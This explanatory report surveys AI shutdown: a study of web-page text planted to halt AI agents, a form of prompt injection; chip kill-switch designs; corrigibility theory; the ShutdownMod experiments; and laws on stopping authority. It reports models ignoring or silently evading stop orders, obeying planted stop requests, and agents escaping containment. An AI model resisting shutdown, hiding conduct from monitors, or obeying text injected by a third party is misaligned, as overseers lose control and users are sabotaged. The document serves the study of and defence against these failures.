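The main measure is the share of agents that stop as soon as they read the text, excluding those that had already refused. The highest rate was 98.11%, for a version of Grok-4.3 that could also process images, but the same method averaged only 47.1% over 13 combinations of models and set-ups. Rates also varied widely between models, averaging 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4 over all methods.

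A criminal who expects such a text can instruct the agent in advance to ignore halt signals on web pages. When the researchers did this with Grok-4.3, the method that was most effective overall stopped it in 31% of trials, down from 71%. All these figures depend on the agent seeing the text, which may not happen on a real site. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

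They then tested the texts on 250 legitimate tasks, using only GPT-5.2. The table compares these results with GPT-5.2's results on harmful requests, which are averaged over three set-ups and include trials in which the model refused before reaching the text.

| Text on the page | Harmful trials halted on reading it | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.66% |
| Text refined with other AI models | 49.96% | 22.00% |
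| Handwritten order to stop | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| Legal warning | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| String produced by mathematical optimisation | 6.12% | 48.39% |

Even the least disruptive of the effective texts reduced the number of tasks completed for legitimate users by almost three-quarters. Lee and colleagues conclude that the switch "stops whatever agent reads it". However, the test counts unfinished tasks rather than halts, and the optimised string prevented many legitimate tasks while halting few harmful ones. Some of the losses may therefore come from agents that became confused and carried on, though the difference is unlikely to matter to a customer whose agent fails to place an order.

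A site owner could stop a data thief's AI agent with text that makes it shut down, but a saboteur could use the same method against legitimate users. This would be a form of prompt injection, a known attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, an attacker who can add text to a shop's pages could stop the agents its customers use. Making agents ignore such text would protect the customers but leave the site owner without this defence.

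Lee and colleagues suggest that site owners put the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would reduce accidental disruption but wouldn't stop a saboteur, who can post it on any page that accepts outside contributions. They also see a need for an authenticated channel that site owners could use to tell agents what they may do on the site. An agent could then follow the owner's instructions and ignore everyone else's. But this works only if the agent's operator chooses to support the channel, and a criminal operator has no reason to.

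### Seizing the control itself

An attacker who takes over a shutdown mechanism can stop the system at will or prevent anyone else from stopping it. In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was built to reprogram the safety controllers, the computers that run the plant's automatic shutdown. Perez writes that investigators discovered the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

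The controllers had detected a fault and stopped the plant, as their designers intended. The accident was fortunate because if the reprogramming had gone unnoticed, the plant could have kept running with controllers that no longer protected it, and the operators might not have known until they needed that protection. In 2020 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on a Russian government research institute that it connected to the malware, though no court has ruled on who was responsible. The identification of the plant as Saudi comes from press reports.

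For an AI operator, the equivalent target is the console from which staff revoke agents' credentials. An intruder there could halt every agent the firm runs, or lock out the staff and keep a hijacked agent working. The firm should therefore have a second way to stop its agents that doesn't depend on the console. If it runs an agent on its own server, for instance, staff can disconnect the machine by hand. Chemical plants have relief valves and physical containment for the same reason, which an attacker can't disable by changing the controllers' software.

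Regular tests are also necessary, because a disabled stop looks exactly like a working one until somebody uses it.

### The dispute over off-switches in chips

A shutdown control in every AI chip would be a much larger target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) argues for one because advanced chips often end up in places with little oversight, through theft, smuggling or ordinary commerce. A government that learned of a serious new danger from AI might have no other way to stop those chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes chip controls in a broader case for the technical and legal means to halt AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who see no need for a halt now should want the world to have that ability.

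A signal to switch off may never reach a chip that is offline in an unknown location, so Petrie's chips would stop unless they regularly received permission to continue. Each would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which work as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
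3. The block verifies the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation the block permits reduces the allowance. At zero, the block stops performing its part of the chip's work.

Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Somebody trying to run a stolen chip would have to defeat most of these blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), proposed a software version that existing chips might support within a year. He noted that it could also benefit manufacturers by letting them sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

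Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes built-in kill switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that they "create single points of failure" and would give attackers a central weakness to exploit. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read users' communications. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip. Nvidia does not object to optional features that users control, such as remote wiping on a phone.

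Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding such requirements, but buyers do worry about remote shutdown. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator demanded documents on an alleged backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chips. Nvidia denied there was one.

Part of the public argument is about a kill switch that the proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, didn't require. The bill had not passed when Nvidia published its objections in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes it as a proposal for chips to verify their location. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) adds that the bill also called for an assessment of ways to stop unauthorised use. In reply to Nvidia, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes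 a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a kill switch. These accounts are compatible because assessing a mechanism doesn't oblige anyone to install it, though Nvidia could reasonably see the assessment as a first step.

Nvidia's objection applies to Petrie's design. Thousands of blocks make the switch harder to bypass, but they all depend on the same authoriser. Petrie acknowledges that the chips would be permanently disabled if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys. He proposes backing up the keys in several locations, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

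A quorum has to balance two risks. If there are n key holders and k of them must sign, an attacker needs k keys to issue false licences, but has to disable only n − k + 1 holders to prevent any licences from being issued. With five holders, the options include:

| Signatures required | Keys to steal to run chips without permission | Holders to disable to stop legitimate chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
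| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree seems a sensible compromise, unless three of them share a weakness, such as the same software or the same government. Backups make a key harder to destroy but give a thief more copies to target. Using a separate key for each batch limits the damage from one theft, but less so if one organisation stores all the keys.

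The length of a licence involves a similar choice. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that an interrupted connection doesn't immediately stop legitimate work. If a licence lasts seven days and the owner renews it daily, the chip can keep working through an outage of about six days. But an authoriser who wants to stop the chip may have to wait a week. Such a switch could eventually disable smuggled chips, but it would be far too slow to stop an agent that is emptying a bank account. Nitzberg's version, which needs a message every minute, would act quickly, but even a brief network fault would cause a shutdown.

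Long licences don't help after a power cut, because Petrie's blocks start with an allowance of zero whenever the chip is switched on. A hospital that lost both power and its internet connection would need new licences before its AI chips could work again. For emergencies, Petrie suggests satellite links or physically carrying the data, which the hospital would need to arrange beforehand.

The blocks could also fail without an attack. If each of a chip's 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly stopping its part of the chip, about 1% of chips would be affected. Petrie accepts that flaws could block legitimate use, but expects manufacturers to control them with the methods they already use for other circuits.

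These measures reduce the danger of a shared point of failure but can't eliminate it, because a chip that needs outside permission will stop if that permission doesn't arrive. Nvidia's alternative, a switch under the owner's control, avoids this dependence and could help a company whose chips are stolen. But it wouldn't stop owners from misusing their own chips, and preventing such misuse is one of the main reasons governments might want an off-switch.

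The risk of attack also depends on relations between countries. Barnett and Scher describe a possible future in which governments slow their rivals' AI development by threatening to sabotage it. A licensing service would then be an obvious target, and a government that kept it offline for long enough could stop a rival's chips without access to the chips themselves.

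## Could a capable system defeat its own shutdown?

An AI system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. Suppose the agent that chases unpaid invoices picks whichever actions it expects to bring in the most money. If staff switch it off at noon, it collects nothing that afternoon, so any action that keeps it running raises its expected total. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), explains that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

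Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown from the people entitled to order them. In this literature, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it would choose the first over the second, whether or not it has feelings.

### How general is the incentive?

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an argument by Turner and colleagues about an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. The agent would have further choices in either room but none after shutting down, so entering one of the rooms is the better move for most goals it might have. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could.

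*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the argument to trained agents. Training rewards an agent for its behaviour in the situations it meets, but many different reward functions (rules that score each outcome) would fit that experience equally well. If one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a situation the agent has never met, swapping the score for shutdown with the score for a state the agent could keep returning to produces another function that fits the training just as well. A sufficiently patient agent that follows this new function will not shut down. At most half of the possible functions therefore favour shutdown if there is one such state, and at most a tenth do if there are nine.

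This count matters only if training is equally likely to produce any of those functions. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that modern systems generalize from familiar cases to new ones, so a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake is unlikely to steal another. By the same reasoning, an agent that has obeyed many stop orders would probably obey one in an unfamiliar setting. He accepts that current training may include too few such orders.

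Thorstad also points out that an agent can have several goals at once, and respect for people's wishes may outweigh the benefit of staying on. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that staying on can become useful to a system, but that not every capable system must resist intervention. The strength of the incentive to stay on depends on what else the agent has learned to pursue in training.

### The off-switch game

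Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent that could disable its off switch would choose to leave it alone. In their game, an agent considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off; or switch itself off. The agent's only goal is to benefit the human, but it isn't sure what would benefit her.

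Suppose the invoice agent is considering a stern final demand to a customer. With probability 0.7 the customer pays and the letter is worth 10 to the firm. With probability 0.3 the customer has already paid and takes its business elsewhere, which costs the firm 20. The employee in charge knows which case it is. The agent's options are worth:

- Acting at once: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1
- Switching itself off: 0
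- Deferring to an employee who never errs: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is best because the employee blocks the letter only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the human is rational and the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even an agent that is 99% sure the letter would do good does slightly better by deferring, with an expected value of 9.9 compared with 9.7 for acting.

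Real employees make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision at rate e, whichever case it is, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.3 × (−20) × e = 7 − 13e

This beats acting at once if e is below 6/13, so the employee can be wrong up to about 46% of the time before the agent does better by ignoring her.

If an agent is certain the letter is good, it values acting at 10 and deferring at 10 × (1 − e), so it gains nothing by deferring and loses value if the employee ever errs. Sometimes an agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly certain, the kind people most need to stop, makes the same calculation.

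A fixed error rate is a simplification. In the paper's own model, people err less often when more is at stake. The probability that the human lets an action proceed is

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where U is the action's value to her and β measures how error-prone she is. With β at 10, the employee would wrongly block the good letter 27% of the time but wrongly approve the bad one only 12% of the time. Deferring would be worth about 4.4.

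In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reworked the game so that the agent learns what the human wants from examples of her choices. In 1,000 simulations with 30 imperfect choices each, an agent that kept only its best estimate of her preferences never deferred to her, while agents that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues see a related problem in language model training, where developers commonly ask people to pick the better of two answers and don't let them say that the answers can't be compared. Someone forced to choose may pick differently on different days, so she looks less reliable than she is, and the agent has less reason to defer to her.

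Making an agent as uncertain as possible is a poor solution because the agent does less useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent was most useful to the human when its uncertainty matched its evidence.

They also acknowledge that in their game the human is the agent's only source of information. If the agent had another way to find out whether the customer had paid, it might do better to disable the switch, check, and then decide for itself. A more basic difficulty is that the game assumes an agent whose goal is the human's benefit. An agent that only wants to maximise payments learns nothing useful from an employee's objection. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a more general version, deference comes from the agent's learned rewards and doesn't require built-in uncertainty about what the human wants, but it does depend on those rewards being right.

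### Agents that learn from interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without any representation of an off switch. Suppose an agent can process invoices by a fast route worth 10 or a slow route worth 6. Staff interrupt half of its fast runs, and an interrupted run is worth nothing. What the agent learns depends on how it estimates the value of a step:

- **Sarsa**, a standard learning algorithm, uses the action the agent actually takes next, including one that staff force on it. It values the fast route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent moves to the slow route, where nobody interrupts it.
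- **Q-learning**, another standard algorithm, uses the best action available next, whether or not the agent gets to take it. It values the fast route at 10, so the agent keeps using it and learns no reason to avoid staff.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call an agent safely interruptible if, even when it is interrupted, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), they showed that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa lacks it, though a simple modification can sometimes make Sarsa safely interruptible.

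*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the result holds only if the agent explores enough, and that interruptions can't take effect every time from the start, or the agent would never learn the task. The interruption must also work by overriding the agent's action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that if shutdown instead fixes the agent's remaining reward at zero, an agent that expects a positive reward gains by preventing shutdown. The proof covers what an agent learns from past interruptions, so an agent that can work out in advance what a switch would do needs a different safeguard.

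### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) seeks a design for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press.

In one theorem, the agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 0.

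| What the agent does | Chance of shutdown | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 5 |
| Tries to prevent pressing | 10% | 9 |
| Tries to cause pressing | 90% | 1 |

The agent tries to prevent shutdown, and would do so at any cost below 4. If it preferred shutdown to staying on, it would try to get the shutdown button pressed instead. Only an agent with no preference between the two has no reason to interfere. But Thornley argues, in Benavoli and colleagues' summary, that an agent must discriminate between outcomes to be useful, so it will often have such a preference.

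In an earlier version, *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley adds that patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent earns 1 a day and values each day's earnings at 90% of the previous day's. All its future earnings are then worth 9 to it, and cutting the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10% is worth 3.6. At 99%, its future earnings are worth 99 and the same cut is worth 39.6. Long projects need patient agents, so this trade-off affects exactly the work people would like to use them for.

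The theorem about the button rests on six assumptions. Most are standard rules of consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Thorstad disputes the conclusion by challenging the sixth assumption, that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tried to manipulate the button. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down changes the agent's situation in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may do harm, as in the off-switch game. It also gives the agent an order to obey or evade, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between the two.

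Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to manipulating its shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an imperfectly obedient agent could still heed an urgent warning that it is about to cause a catastrophe. His reply is weaker for everyday shutdowns. A firm might stop its invoice agent to save money or install an update. Such an order gives the agent almost no information about harm, so the agent would comply only out of respect for orders.

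As a remedy, Thornley proposes an agent that compares two outcomes only if it would run for the same length of time in both. Such an agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, so it has no reason to give anything up for a longer one. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid games to behave this way. They rewarded the agents for choosing at random among the possible game lengths and for collecting as many coins as they could within each, and the agents came close to the ideal on both measures.

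Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An ordinary agent chooses the long game and gets ten. The trained agent picks each length half the time and averages 5.5, yet it gets a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure, which compares it only with the best possible result for each length. They recognise that this measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss may be worth accepting for a system that could do great damage, but it is hard to justify for one that staff can switch off by other means.

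### Ranking shutdown above the task

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown order absolute priority over the agent's task. A fixed bonus for complying isn't enough, because the agent will evade the order when its remaining tasks are worth more than the bonus. Suppose each task is worth 10 and the bonus is 25. With one task left, the agent gets 25 for complying and 10 for carrying on, so it complies. With three tasks left, carrying on is worth 30, so it evades the order. A larger bonus only raises the number of remaining tasks at which this happens. An infinite bonus makes every compliant option worth infinity, so the agent can't tell good work from bad.

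One proposed solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent compares its options on compliance first and considers the value of the task only to break a tie. A shutdown order then takes priority however valuable the task is. When the order is to keep running, running ranks higher, so the agent doesn't seek shutdown either.

The proof assumes that people may err about the task but not about the shutdown order. The agent would therefore give a mistaken order the same absolute priority as a justified one, and would also obey an impostor if it believed the order was genuine. Benavoli and colleagues expect the surrounding arrangements to make a stop safe, as when a qualified pilot takes over after somebody switches off the autopilot. They leave open how to build this priority into a real system. Ordinary training data may not produce it. If the examples don't record whether the human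 wanted a shutdown at the time, the agent learns to favour whichever choice was more common.

### Making shutdown the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, reverses the incentive to avoid shutdown by making shutdown the system's main goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) observes that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe but not very useful, because it stops instead of doing its job. Conitzer therefore adds useful work as a secondary goal and puts the off button where only a dangerously capable system could reach it.

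His design puts the shutdown button between two containers, one inside the other. The outer container is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability could escape it and reach the button. For example, the developer could set up a public web page that shuts the system down when the system visits it. A system that unexpectedly gained free access to the internet would use it to switch itself off. A weaker system couldn't reach the page, so it would keep working.

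Conitzer offers an informal proof that this would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous system. It requires that for every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level at which:

1. a system can already leave the inner container;
2. developers test such a system before they try anything stronger;
3. that system immediately leaves the container and presses the button;
4. developers then stop building stronger systems.

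He calls these assumptions strong, and each could fail. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or progress might jump past the intermediate level. The system might delay its shutdown to finish other work, or change the world around it to make sure the shutdown succeeds. The fourth assumption looks the least secure because it depends on people who have a reason to break it. A company whose expensive new product has switched itself off could strengthen the inner container and try again.

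The proposal would also expose legitimate users to a new kind of interruption. Conitzer imagines a system that works well for years, so that people come to depend on it heavily, and then discovers how to shut itself down. If a widely publicised discovery made the shutdown possible, earlier versions might shut down too, and users would have no working version to go back to. He suggests that the ways out of the inner container should be problems that a system solves either at once or never.

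### What current models do

In controlled experiments, some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Thorstad notes that clearer instructions greatly reduced this interference in some of them and, in one follow-up, eliminated it. In July 2026, according to Perez, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents the company meant to keep isolated from one another took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. That incident is evidence that agents can escape containment, but no agent refused an order to stop.

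In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured how recent models respond to a direct order to stop. They inserted a stop request into recordings of agents working on software tasks and observed what the model did next. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to news that the task had been cancelled. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or check a digital signature that proved who had sent the request. They tested seven models on 150 tasks, inserting each of six requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials.

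Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In a separate test, they planted a stop request that the agent was supposed to ignore in files and query results it read during its work. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, which had the highest overall rate.

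| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

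When models couldn't check who sent a shutdown request, those that obeyed genuine requests most often also tended to obey planted ones. Some apparent resistance is therefore caution that would protect a legitimate user from an impostor. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests when it couldn't verify them, but none when it could. Biyani and colleagues tested planted requests only without the signature check, so their results don't show whether it would also have protected the models that stopped too readily.

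In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 received a warning about its computing budget that included an order to stop, it hurried to complete the repair. In these cases the models gave the task priority over the order, which Benavoli and colleagues want to reverse.

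The wording of the stop request also made a difference. In the developers' sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, while the failure rate across all seven models was only 0.3% when the request said the task was cancelled. An operator could test several wordings on its own agents before it needs to stop one.

A model that doesn't comply often gives no sign of it. In the runs without a signature check, the model continued with the task in 77% of the non-compliant responses without registering a refusal or a delay. Staff who watch only for refusals would miss most of the non-compliant responses.

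The figures also look worse than they are for other reasons. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses on developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, which may reflect confusion about the options. On one of the benchmarks, about half of the non-compliant responses included no reason, and a stated reason needn't be the real cause. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly notes that when the small model in its test chooses to stay on rather than stop, the choice doesn't demonstrate a motive of self-preservation.

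The figures could also be too low, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Biyani and colleagues had outside judges assess how recognisable their tests were, and those built from real developers' sessions looked significantly less like tests than those built from benchmarks. The resistance rate on the session-based tests fell between the rates on the two benchmarks, so the results do not clearly show that less obvious tests produce more resistance.

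None of these rates measures how often deployed agents carry on after staff order them to stop. The tests are also a poor guide to how models would behave in a catastrophe. Thorstad notes that the best-known shutdown experiment involved maths problems, where carrying on did no significant harm. A model that finishes a set of exercises against instructions might or might not stop if warned that lives were at risk.

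### Keeping the switch out of reach

Since neither theory nor testing can yet guarantee that a capable system will accept shutdown, the safer design doesn't rely on its cooperation. The switch, the trigger that sets it off and the evidence behind the trigger should all lie outside the system's reach. For the invoice agent, this means:

- **Switch:** the agent's login can't restore its own credentials or start another copy.
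- **Trigger:** the agent can't edit the limit on daily emails that suspends it.
- **Evidence:** the count of emails comes from the mail server, because a log that the agent writes itself could be wrong or incomplete.

The evidence is the easiest of the three to overlook. OpenAI's monitor reads text that the monitored model produces, and that text could be misleading, so the company also needs an independent record of what its agents did.

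People are harder to isolate from an AI system. Conitzer points out that a system limited to text messages could still persuade somebody to change the computers around it. An employee deciding whether to stop an agent should therefore not have to depend on the agent's account of what it is doing.

A model's refusal has no effect unless the surrounding program carries it out, which is a strong reply to much of the worry about resistance. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) allows for this in its formal model, which separates the system's decision to obey from whether the system and its sub-agents have actually shut down. On the benchmarks in *ShutdownMod*, most non-compliant responses were further commands for the task, which would have had no effect if somebody had ended the program that carries them out.

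The reply is right for an ordinary office agent, but it fails if the program gives the agent power over its own shutdown, for instance by letting it manage the server it runs on. The program would then carry out the model's requests to resist shutdown as it would any other. Before relying on this protection, a firm needs to check which of the agent's permissions could affect the switch, and remove them.

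## Who should have the authority to stop a system or restart it?

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort X-rays by urgency. The developer hosts the model, and the hospital runs the program that sends it the images. A radiologist thinks the system is putting urgent cases at the back of the queue. She could stop the hospital's program, the developer could withdraw the model from every hospital that uses it, or a regulator could order the hospital or the developer to act. If she is wrong, stopping the system may make patients wait longer.

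Perez breaks the question of authority into four parts:

- **Technical affordances:** what can be stopped, where, how quickly and with what side effects?
- **Interruption authority:** who may stop it, under what conditions and against whose objection?
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence is enough to justify a stop?
- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting one?

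People can disagree about who should decide to stop a system even when it is clear who is able to stop it. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, the company could cut off access. But Perez observes that the government and Anthropic disagreed about who should make the decision, on what evidence, and who should have the final say on the model's safety.

### What existing rules cover

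Perez surveyed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding stopping requirement, by which he means a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the ability to stop. The seven are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

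Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others apply to a service or a licence. California's act, for instance, requires a developer to revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee has removed the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

"Seven in forty" makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would give seven in 28. Several others are voluntary standards or company policies, which nobody would expect to contain binding law. Perez also left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as the Texas vehicle code, which lets the state suspend a driverless vehicle's authorisation. A regulator might therefore be able to stop the X-ray system under medical-device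 law even if no AI law gives it that power. The survey still shows that laws written for AI rarely settle who may stop it.

The power to stop a system may also not cover the part that needs stopping. Perez found no instrument in force that covers an AI system's servers, chips or power supply, and none that provides for stopping several parts at once.

The EU act can also place the duty to act on a company that lacks the ability to do so. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the duties of the provider, the act's term for the company that puts a system on the market. If a medical software company relabels the X-ray system, it becomes the provider, although the original developer still runs the model. The original developer must cooperate in proving that the system complies with the rules, but the act doesn't mention cooperation in stopping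 it.

### Developer, operator or government?

The best argument for giving developers the authority is that they can act immediately and for every user. If a fault affects every hospital, only the developer or its cloud partner can stop the model itself. The strongest objection is that the developer would have a conflict of interest, because it loses revenue by stopping a popular model. Hospitals would also bear much of the harm from a needless shutdown, and outsiders can seldom check the developer's reasons.

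Developers have made few commitments about stopping their systems either. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one already running. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 proved that a developer can halt a running model, but developers haven't committed to when they would do so.

Perez writes that operators such as banks, hospitals and airlines encounter AI failures before the developer does. A hospital also knows whether enough radiologists are on duty to take over from an AI system. But it can stop only its own use of the system. Beyond warning the developer and the regulator, it has no say in whether the system keeps running elsewhere.

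A more serious objection is that the operator may not be able to tell what is wrong. An airline has its own engineers and flight data for aircraft it didn't build, and an independent body investigates accidents. Operators can't inspect a hosted model in the same way, so they depend on the developer's account of it.

Governments have a claim to this authority because serious harm often falls on people who are neither developers nor customers, and because a government can compel several companies to act together. But officials have the least direct contact with the system and would get most of their evidence from the developer. One mistaken order could stop every hospital's system on the same day. A government could also use the power for reasons unrelated to safety.

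The three claims conflict less if authority depends on how much is being stopped. The hospital should be able to stop its own system without permission, since it is responsible for the patients either way. Withdrawing the model from every hospital needs stronger evidence, because many more people would lose it. A government order is easiest to justify when outsiders are in danger and the companies won't act.

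### Whose evidence counts?

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires the operator of a high-risk system to suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The provider writes the instructions, and the operator decides whether it has such a reason. A hospital that is short of radiologists therefore has a motive to decide that it doesn't. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, and he found only two risk triggers that don't depend on the regulated company's judgment. One, in Korea, applies when there is imminent harm to life or body. The other, a transitional rule in Vietnam, covers systems that were running before the law took effect and applies when a state authority itself finds that they could cause serious harm.

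Governments usually learn of incidents from the companies, whose reports can be slow to arrive. Under the EU act, a provider has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if somebody has died and two in certain other cases, such as widespread infringements. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (which takes effect in January 2027) require a report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither state law gives the recipient of the report the power to stop the system.

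Perez argues that AI laws also leave out bystanders. Anyone near an escalator may decide to stop it, but a member of the public who notices an AI system failing has no comparable role. Under the EU act, a job applicant affected by a high-risk system can obtain an explanation and complain to the authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. From January 2027, people in Colorado will be able to request human review of an adverse decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

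Perez accepts that these rights suit someone who wants one decision reconsidered. They are much less useful to an applicant who notices that the system rejects everyone over 50.

Relying on the developer's evidence may also become riskier. Anthropic's policy warns that future AI systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and be able to obscure the evidence. The policy recommends very high standards of evidence, but Perez considers that a poor response. He seems right, because a high standard helps only if the evidence is genuine.

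### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), the most detailed American proposal, would let the government make the final decision. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It imposes duties on companies that operate such a system or a product built on it, offer it to third parties over a hosted service or similar connection, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both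 definitions every year, so the thresholds could change without a new vote in Congress.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Either the company or the Secretary could identify a user for suspension, on the grounds that the user poses a risk of a serious incident, a crime or a breach of the company's terms of service. The risk of a terms-of-service breach is a surprisingly broad ground for an emergency law. The bill requires the company to be able to suspend such a user, but doesn't clearly require it to do so whenever the Secretary names one.

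The Secretary's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", which means any of the following outside structured testing:

- the sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system's concealment of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
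- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the clause about deaths and damage sets a minimum amount of harm, so a coding agent that hid one failed test from its monitor might meet the definition. The Secretary wouldn't have to respond to such a trivial case, but the definition wouldn't rule out a response.

An emergency order would work like this:

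1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, then determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy, from suspending one account to a complete shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating records, and confirms that it has complied.
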